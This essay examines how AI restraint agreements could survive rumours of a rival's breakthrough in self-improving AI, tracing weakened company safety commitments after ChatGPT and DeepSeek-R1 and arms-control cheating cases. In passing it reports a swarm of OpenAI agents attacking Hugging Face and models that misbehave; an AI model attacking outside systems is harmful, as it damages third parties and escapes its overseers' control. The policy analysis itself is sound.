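# Designing AI restraint agreements to withstand news of a rival's breakthrough

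## What a restraint agreement is and why a rival's advance can break it

A restraint agreement is any commitment by two or more AI developers or governments to pause, cap or slow AI development. In the simplest case, two companies in rival countries promise each other not to train a model above a fixed size, and both keep the promise for eight months. Then an engineer leaves one company and tells a friend at the other that her old employer's models now do most of the design work on their successors. The friend tells his chief executive. The engineer may be right, or she may be repeating gossip or describing work that the agreement allows. The chief executive has a large data centre that is half idle because of the promise, and his board wants to know by Friday whether to keep it that way.

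The engineer was describing self-improving AI, which does enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors. Researchers also call the process recursive self-improvement. It comes in degrees, so there is no single day on which a company acquires it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published research arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. "They are close to self-improving AI" could therefore describe several companies at once, or a single company far ahead of the rest.

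The claim alarms a rival more than news of a better product would. A company that trails by a few months on an ordinary product can usually catch up, but if each generation of models speeds up the building of the next, a lag of a few months may grow too large to close. Forecasters disagree about how strongly these gains would compound, but the chief executive has to decide before they settle the question.

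The two companies are participants in the agreement, and a developer or state that has promised nothing is an outsider. The engineer's story is a breakthrough report, meaning any news, rumour, leak or intelligence that a rival has made or is close to making a major advance.

### Why each side wants the agreement and fears it

Take one participant, A, and its rival, B. Each can hold to the limit or race. For A the outcomes look like this:

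| | B holds to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds to the limit** | A keeps its place relative to B, and safety research gains time | A falls behind, perhaps for good, and still has to live with whatever B builds |
| **A races** | A pulls ahead, with less time for safety, until B finds out | Both rush, both run the risks, and neither can count on the lead |

A would rather both sides hold than both race, even if it neither likes nor trusts B, and that preference is the whole case for an agreement. But A's worst outcome is to hold while B races. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the American companies as caught in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

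Strictly speaking, Martin describes what game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, in which A is content to hold as long as B does and races only out of fear that B won't. A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because A would rather race even if it knew B was holding. Assurance alone then doesn't help, and only penalties, or the prospect of losing future cooperation, keep A in line. It isn't obvious which game AI developers are in. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from staff of the leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which sounds like an assurance game. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, though a comment to reporters is weak evidence of how a government ranks its options.

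This difference matters for breakthrough reports because A's choice in an assurance game depends on what it believes B is doing. A weighs the harm of being the only one restrained, multiplied by the chance that B is racing, against the harm of wrecking a working agreement, multiplied by the chance that B is holding. It stays in while the first is smaller. Self-improving AI makes the harm of being left behind very large, so even a small chance that the engineer is right can lead A to act on a rumour it would have ignored in another industry.

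The rumour can lead A to break the agreement even if A doesn't believe it. A only has to suspect that B has heard it too, expects A to panic, and is getting ready to race for that reason. A prisoner's dilemma adds a further difficulty, because there A keeps to the agreement only because B could retaliate in later years. If A comes to think that one lead will settle the contest for good, the prospect of retaliation does little to deter it.

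### Four kinds of news

The engineer's story could be true in several ways, or it could be false. Each possibility calls for a different answer from A.

If B is cheating, for example by training the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, A has a grievance under the agreement. To remedy it, A needs evidence that third parties will accept, and then enough pressure to make B stop or lose what it gained. A could also leave the agreement, but that is a poor first move because it releases B from every limit B was still respecting.

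Or B may have advanced within the rules. A cap on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) doesn't prevent anyone from finding a better way to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that the capability of models trained at a given scale rises rapidly as algorithms and data improve. A then has a real problem even though B has broken no rule. The sensible response is to change the limit for both sides. B will resist this once it is ahead, so they should agree on how to reopen the limit before either gains a lead. If A punishes B instead, every participant learns that following the rules won't protect them from punishment.

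The engineer may be wrong about which company made the advance, and it may belong to a developer outside the agreement. In that case nobody has broken a promise, and A and B face the same problem. How soon this could happen depends on who has signed. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Participants can try to bring the outsider in, put pressure on it, or loosen their own limits together. A shouldn't treat the outsider's advance as a reason to race against B, because B would respond in kind and the participants would then be racing each other as well as the outsider.

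Finally, the story may be false or greatly exaggerated. In that case, A should keep to the limit and help establish the truth. False alarms are dangerous because participants may react to them as if they were true. If A starts up its idle data centre in response, B will have an accurate report that a rival is racing.

When the report arrives, A can't tell which of these cases it is in. This complicates drafting a breakthrough exception, a clause that lets a participant loosen or leave its commitments because a rival has advanced. If the drafters write only "a major advance by a rival", they give A the same freedom in every case, even when the rival hasn't advanced.

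### What people have proposed

No binding restraint agreement on advanced AI exists as of early December 2026, so no company or government has yet had to hold that Friday meeting under one. Serious proposals do exist, and they differ widely in what they would limit.

*Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is the most modest. Its page lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option to slow down later.

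Amodei went further in September. Besides the acceleration, he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His plan begins with outside evaluators embedded in each company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons is the most feasible, testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still.

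In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published "AI 2040: Plan A". The plan proposes that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. A ceiling on AI capability would then rise for both countries at the same time. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a cheater using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

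MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the strictest. It would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would prohibit repeating that run. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A council led by the United States and China would govern the halt, which might last decades. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for this doesn't exist.

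These choices decide what would count as cheating. A bare compute cap allows any advance that comes from a new training method, however frightening. Plan A's ceiling applies to capability, so a model above it is a violation no matter how its makers built it. MIRI's team would cover new training methods by restricting research as well, but research is harder to monitor than a data centre, and they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. A speed limit looks hardest to police, since participants would first have to agree on how to measure speed.

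### The case against slowing, and what governments have done

The Trump administration opposes the idea. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, the president blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, as Superville and Tang reported. He also argued that winning would help with the risks. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress stayed divided. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to White House pool reports cited in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Still, the administration seems to object to standing rules more than to ever holding a model back. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend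 two models for several weeks in the summer, and its officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Nolan recounts.

The argument about China is strong against a pause by one country, and MIRI's own six-month estimate supports it. It is weaker against a joint limit, where it depends on whether each side could catch the other cheating. A harder version of the argument is that a joint limit would make the leader give up its lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept a deal partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Amodei replies that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast sacrifices little strategic advantage, which may be true of a mild speed limit but can't be true of MIRI's halt.

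Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, would persist during the delay, and Astral Codex Ten's author worries that an agreement that drags on will collapse anyway. MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian control. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two would be useful, since current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

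The charge of self-interest is harder to assess. Leading companies could benefit from a limit that preserves their lead. But Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown, and Martin points out that AI stocks fell that week.

The two governments have made some progress but have no treaty. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on such guardrails in Shenzhen on 19 November. This is a single report, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech there the same day. Even if accurate, it describes nothing binding.

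On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. In December they agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. These dated commitments are still voluntary, none of them caps the pace of development, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

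## What happened to AI safety commitments after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

Companies had made voluntary safety commitments for years before the White House accord, and a rival's success twice put those commitments under sudden pressure. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and surprised much larger companies. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The commitments in force on those dates were mostly promises to review products before release, pay for safety work, or stay out of certain uses. Hardly any limited the pace of development, so they weren't restraint agreements. But executives had to choose between keeping a promise and moving faster just after learning of a rival's success, and a restraint agreement would have to survive the same choice.

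Many commitments weakened after each shock, but for some of the best-known examples there isn't a good case that the shock was the cause. The case is good when a document or someone who was in the room names the rival as the reason, and the change hadn't already begun before the news arrived.

### Google's "code red"

More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, but it wasn't obviously a technical breakthrough. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), the computing professor Mark Riedl said the underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta already had. Meta had released a similar chatbot three months before ChatGPT, to little interest, and Google was letting the public try a limited version of its own chatbot, LaMDA. In December 2022, Google's executives learned that people badly wanted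 such a product and that another company was supplying it.

Google had made several promises that applied to chatbots. In 2018, after staff protested against a contract to provide computer vision for Pentagon drones, it published a set of AI principles, and a responsible innovation group had the job of upholding them. In 2021 it pledged to double its AI ethics team. It also scored products on their readiness in categories such as fairness and child safety. Google acted on its caution before ChatGPT, holding back a chatbot called Meena in 2020 as too risky, according to a New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

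Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, Google's council of executives for reviewing advanced technology met to discuss the company's AI plans. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the council that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release AI products. Jen Gennai, who ran the responsible innovation group, later summed up Walker's message for her staff as "Let's get in line," according to a recording that the Times reviewed.

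That month Google went into what its managers called a "code red". Another New York Times report, reprinted in Khaleej Times, says Pichai declared it. He later said he hadn't used the phrase but didn't deny that somebody had (Fortune, 2023). Company slides described a fast-track review, the Green Lane, that pushed reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. Development teams would also conduct some reviews of their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

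At a meeting in December, Gennai suggested that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent instead of 99, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Products still had to score 100 percent on child safety.

In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai gave a different account, saying that reviewers had no say over whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had listed additional risks in the document, and that senior leaders then chose a limited launch with extra safeguards. Bard opened to some users on 21 March. On either account, the reviewers had no power to delay the release.

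ChatGPT's release explains Google's faster reviews and lower thresholds well, because Google made those changes within weeks, its own slides record them, and insiders link them to ChatGPT. It explains the weakness of Google's ethics staff less well, because Google had already pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by February 2021. Gebru told the Washington Post that people who warned of harms had never had power, and that Google had been slow because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. Some of the caution was commercial, since a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements and may increase the company's liability. A former engineer also said that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, so some kind of launch may have been coming anyway.

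It is less clear whether Google kept its promise to double the ethics team, or whether ChatGPT was the reason if it didn't. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers, who described the team as disempowered and demoralised. The team lost at least three members in January 2023, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

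### Microsoft's head start

From the outside, Microsoft looks like another company that panicked. On 7 February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today", Semafor reported. The chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited them to five turns. In March Sam Schillace, one of its technology executives, emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. That month Microsoft also laid off what remained of its Ethics and Society team, though its head of responsible AI said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

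But much of this began before ChatGPT. Employees had put their objections to the planned chatbot in writing by about May 2022. Nadella decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most of the ethics team into other groups. ChatGPT's success may well have shortened the timetable and hardened attitudes like Schillace's. Still, Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and was helping to develop the technology that surprised Google.

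Microsoft's clearest failure involved a safety board it shared with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing of the chatbot to November 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, so it can hardly have caused the decision to test.

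OpenAI's directors weren't formally told about the test either. According to passages of the investigation reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, chief executive Sam Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, and one of them learned of "the breach" only because an employee took her aside as she was leaving. Microsoft says it did put GPT-4 through the joint review, which could be true of the later general release.

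### Claude's delay and the letter asking for a pause

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and deliberately held it back from release, using it for safety research instead. Amodei said in February 2026, in an interview covered by NDTV, that an early release could have pressured other companies to rush out models without proper checks. In March 2023, *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that Anthropic had begun deploying Claude because the gap between it and what the public could already use had narrowed. Anthropic broke no public promise, since it had never made one to wait, but by its own account its restraint ended because of its rivals' progress. There was also a sound argument for ending it, because keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race that ChatGPT had started.

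OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the pause never happened.

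The labs ignored a request rather than breaking an agreement. The nearest thing to a prior promise was OpenAI's statement in February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied that the point had come, but OpenAI had never described how anyone would recognise it, so they could not show that OpenAI was already bound.

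Pichai gave the other reason for refusing when an interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. According to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), he asked what that would mean if others weren't doing the same, and said that no pause could work without governments. This answer was convenient for a company trying to catch up, but a chief executive in an assurance game, who would pause if he were confident that others would too, would also give it. Under the letter's terms, he had no way to check whether anyone else had paused.

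The letter did have some influence. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and describes the safety commitments and regulation that followed as part of the wider debate. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, called the companies' new voluntary commitments "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the signatories had damaged their standing with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

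### New promises before the next shock

AI companies made more formal safety commitments in the months after ChatGPT's release than in the years before it. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models for dangers before release and report publicly on what the models could do. Anthropic had announced in March that it planned to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet matching safety standards, and it published a policy along those lines in September. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and four more joined them later. Each agreed to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks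 below that level.

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, formed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team received between 1 and 2%, much of it on the oldest and worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, complained to the chief technology officer, who replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Nobody in this account blames a rival's advance, and the promise seems to have failed because of ordinary competition for chips inside the company.

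### R1 and the Paris deadline

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The alarm took a week to spread, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors misread DeepSeek's stated training cost.

Two weeks after that, on 10 and 11 February, the companies' frameworks were due in Paris. This is the clearest test in the record, because the companies had agreed on both the task and the date before R1 appeared. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before R1 appeared. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February, as did the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42. Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft, which covered future models but none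 that it was then developing. It promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline too. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the signatories that published nothing, and DeepSeek had never signed.

A company could publish a framework without slowing down, so these documents are weak evidence that it would stop when its framework required it. Compliance with the older White House promises was patchy. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki from EA Crux Project, reports that an August 2025 study of 16 companies gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, against an average of 53%. Still, if a rival's breakthrough makes companies abandon their commitments, at least some of the big developers should have used R1 as an excuse in February 2025, and none of them did so for the promise to publish a framework.

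### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's releases

Google's 2018 principles included a list of applications it wouldn't pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The list survived the code red, and *Responsible AI*, Google's review of its work in 2022, still referred to applications the company would not pursue. On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after R1's release, Google deleted the list. Explaining the new principles, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They didn't mention DeepSeek. Other companies had already loosened their restrictions before R1. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Competition was a stated reason for Google's change, but we can only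 guess whether R1 contributed to it.

Altman, by contrast, named his rival's model. On 27 January he called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", without specifying which. OpenAI's o3-mini model came out four days later, but that was on schedule, since the company had said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. Deep research, an agent that compiles long reports from the web, is a better candidate for a release that was moved up. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February and published the accompanying safety report on 25 February, when it widened access. OpenAI said it had done the safety testing before the first launch. The late report is consistent with a hurried release but doesn't prove one.

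There were more signs of haste later that spring. The same wiki cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing of some models from months to days. It also says that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without the usual safety documents. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Google called its model experimental, as it had with Bard, and published the document some weeks after the launch. By then each company faced several strong competitors at home, so there is no good reason to single out DeepSeek as the cause.

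### What governments did

President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, so revoking it removed one of the few binding duties then in force. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, but that can't explain the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024.

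On 27 January Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". Two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The tone had changed, but the French hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title in 2024, and Vance was describing the policy that Trump had campaigned on. R1 probably made that policy easier to defend, but it is hard to find a government promise on AI safety that R1 ended.

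Legislators continued to regulate AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act began to impose duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, as planned, though the European Commission proposed that November to postpone other parts of the Act. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty.

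Even the Trump administration partly returned to safety commitments. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lobbying had reportedly reduced the period from 90 days. Chatham House also says the government still feared losing its edge over China, so that fear evidently doesn't rule out a safety commitment, though it may keep one short and voluntary.

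### Anthropic's retreat in 2026

A year after R1, Anthropic made the plainest admission that competition had weakened a safety promise. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in late February 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, in effect tying any delay to its lead over rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by The Next Web, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military uses of its models, but Kaplan attributed the change to the rapid advance of AI and to competitors as a group, without naming any one breakthrough. A restraint agreement could likewise fail under general competitive pressure, without any report of a breakthrough.

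Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was too powerful for public release. Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws in testing, and the company worked with cybersecurity firms to fix them first. Anthropic held the model back even though it had just weakened its written promise, so a company's conduct can be better than its written commitments as well as worse. By July 2026, frameworks were common enough that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies on them as one of six areas of safety practice.

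### A trigger, a waiting period, a verifier and a cost for leaving

Most of these commitments had no trigger, meaning a defined event that would bring a duty into force or let a company relax one. OpenAI's "at some point" is the clearest example. Google had no stated condition for lowering its fairness threshold, so the popularity of a competitor's product was enough for Google to lower it. Loose categories also let companies avoid their duties, as when Google called Bard an experiment and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI had defined thresholds, but they didn't help because Microsoft could go ahead without the board.

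No one had to wait before changing course, either. Google began relaxing its reviews the same month it learned of the threat from ChatGPT, Altman promised earlier releases on the day Nvidia's shares collapsed, and Google abandoned its weapons pledge by editing a web page. A delay of a few weeks would have given Google's executives time to ask whether OpenAI had a lead in technology or only a better-timed product, and given everyone time to read DeepSeek's cost figures properly, though it wouldn't have made ChatGPT less popular.

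Companies mostly verified their own commitments. Gennai could rewrite her own reviewers' assessment. The public learned how much compute the superalignment team was getting only because its members talked, and OpenAI still disputes part of their account. The India test had bypassed the joint board, which the public learned roughly a year and a half later, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times. Outside graders such as the Future of Life Institute now compare companies, but they rely partly on surveys the companies fill in.

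Companies also lost little by abandoning their promises. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a promise a "costly signal" when the sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. Nearly all the promises here were public statements, which CSET classes as "tying hands", and these bind a company only as far as its audience is willing to punish a retreat. Google got some bad press over Bard and the weapons pledge. Anthropic lost far more by showing restraint, since by Amodei's account it gave up its early lead in the market when it kept Claude private in 2022. California's law does impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company might publish a framework to avoid that fine, but it wouldn't hold back if it believed a rival was about to pull ahead for good.

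## How arms control treaties fared when a member was caught cheating

A company that drops a voluntary safety promise mostly risks bad press, but a state that breaks an arms control treaty violates a legal obligation, and other states are watching it with satellites, spies and sometimes inspectors. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that detection might not be enough to deter cheating. He argued that a government thinking about cheating cares less about whether others will find out than about whether it will still be better off once they have. If it expects to talk them out of responding, or to put up with their response, even excellent inspections won't deter it.

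Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed what could happen to a cheater. World opinion could turn against it. The injured country could respond politically, restore the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, or go further and punish the cheater. Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought that restoring the balance was a weak deterrent. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that a cheater gains if it escapes notice and, if caught, only ends up where it would have been anyway. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Real punishment also hurts the punisher, which has to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

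The same reasoning applies to a restraint agreement on AI. If A catches B training a forbidden model and responds only by starting up its own idle data centre, B is roughly where it would have been if it had never signed.

Opponents of arms control sometimes quote Iklé's question as if it had no answer. Governments have had to find one several times since.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences that covered their whole territory. Such a defence would need enormous radars that take five to seven years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outward. In July 1983, American intelligence analysts found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast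 across Soviet territory (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). The analysts had missed it for a year or more, even though one of its buildings would eventually stand 270 feet high.

American agencies agreed from the start that the Soviet radar in Siberia broke the treaty, though their first report to Congress, in January 1984, said only that it "almost certainly" did. By August 1988 the US government (1988) was calling it a significant violation of a central part of the treaty. The agencies never agreed on the radar's purpose. Defense Department officials thought the site ideal for directing a missile defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for early warning and filled the last gap in Soviet coverage. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that a senior CIA official also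 told Congress the radar was vulnerable to attack, which led some analysts to doubt its value for missile defence.

The Soviets insisted that the radar tracked objects in space. But in a private note from December 1986, later published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty.

The dispute lasted six years. American delegates first raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about the treaty. The commission didn't settle the dispute, but Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, think it helped. Both sides reached a shared understanding of the facts, and the Soviet delegates had to concede that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space.

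From 1985 ministers and presidents took over the dispute. Mikhail Gorbachev's government offered to stop building the radar if the Americans stopped work on theirs in Greenland and Britain. Later it offered to remove the equipment if the Americans promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The Americans wanted the radar torn down. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* quotes an ambassador who saw the quarrel as a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get a confession and the Soviets determined not to give one.

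In September 1989, Gorbachev gave in and promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers began taking it down only in spring 1990. The treaty stayed in force until 2002, when it ended for unrelated reasons.

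The treaty survived partly because the radar hardly mattered. Podvig and Woolf call its military significance "questionable" and point out that the United States didn't need to do anything to deny the Soviets a benefit from it. This explains why American officials could argue for six years without falling behind, but Gorbachev gave in because he wanted better relations and a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, START, which American officials reportedly said would be hard to conclude while the radar stood. Koch and colleagues also credit American persistence, though they concede that the United States made few threats. It even signed another arms treaty in December 1987, nine months after President Reagan had called compliance with old agreements essential for new ones.

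A later episode suggests that military importance doesn't determine how hard a government presses a complaint. START barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type. Podvig and Woolf say this could count as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise couldn't have. The United States chose not to press the complaint, and the treaty's joint commission agreed that the new missile's container would carry a red box so that inspectors could tell it from the old one.

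### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used germ weapons. The final text instead sends complaints to the Security Council, where either superpower could veto an investigation (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, 2019). The Soviet Union secretly ran an offensive programme in breach of the treaty for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

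American officials suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention long before they could prove it. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* flatly made the accusation. It also accused the Soviets of supplying toxins to their allies in Southeast Asia. The Reagan administration failed to build support for these toxin allegations, known as "yellow rain", and Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded that America had muddled its evidence. The episode damaged America's credibility, although its charge about the Soviet weapons programme was correct.

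Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected. He had directed one of the programme's four major research institutes, according to the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013). In 1992 Russia admitted the violation. According to CISSM (2019), this is the only time a superpower has confessed to totally violating an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

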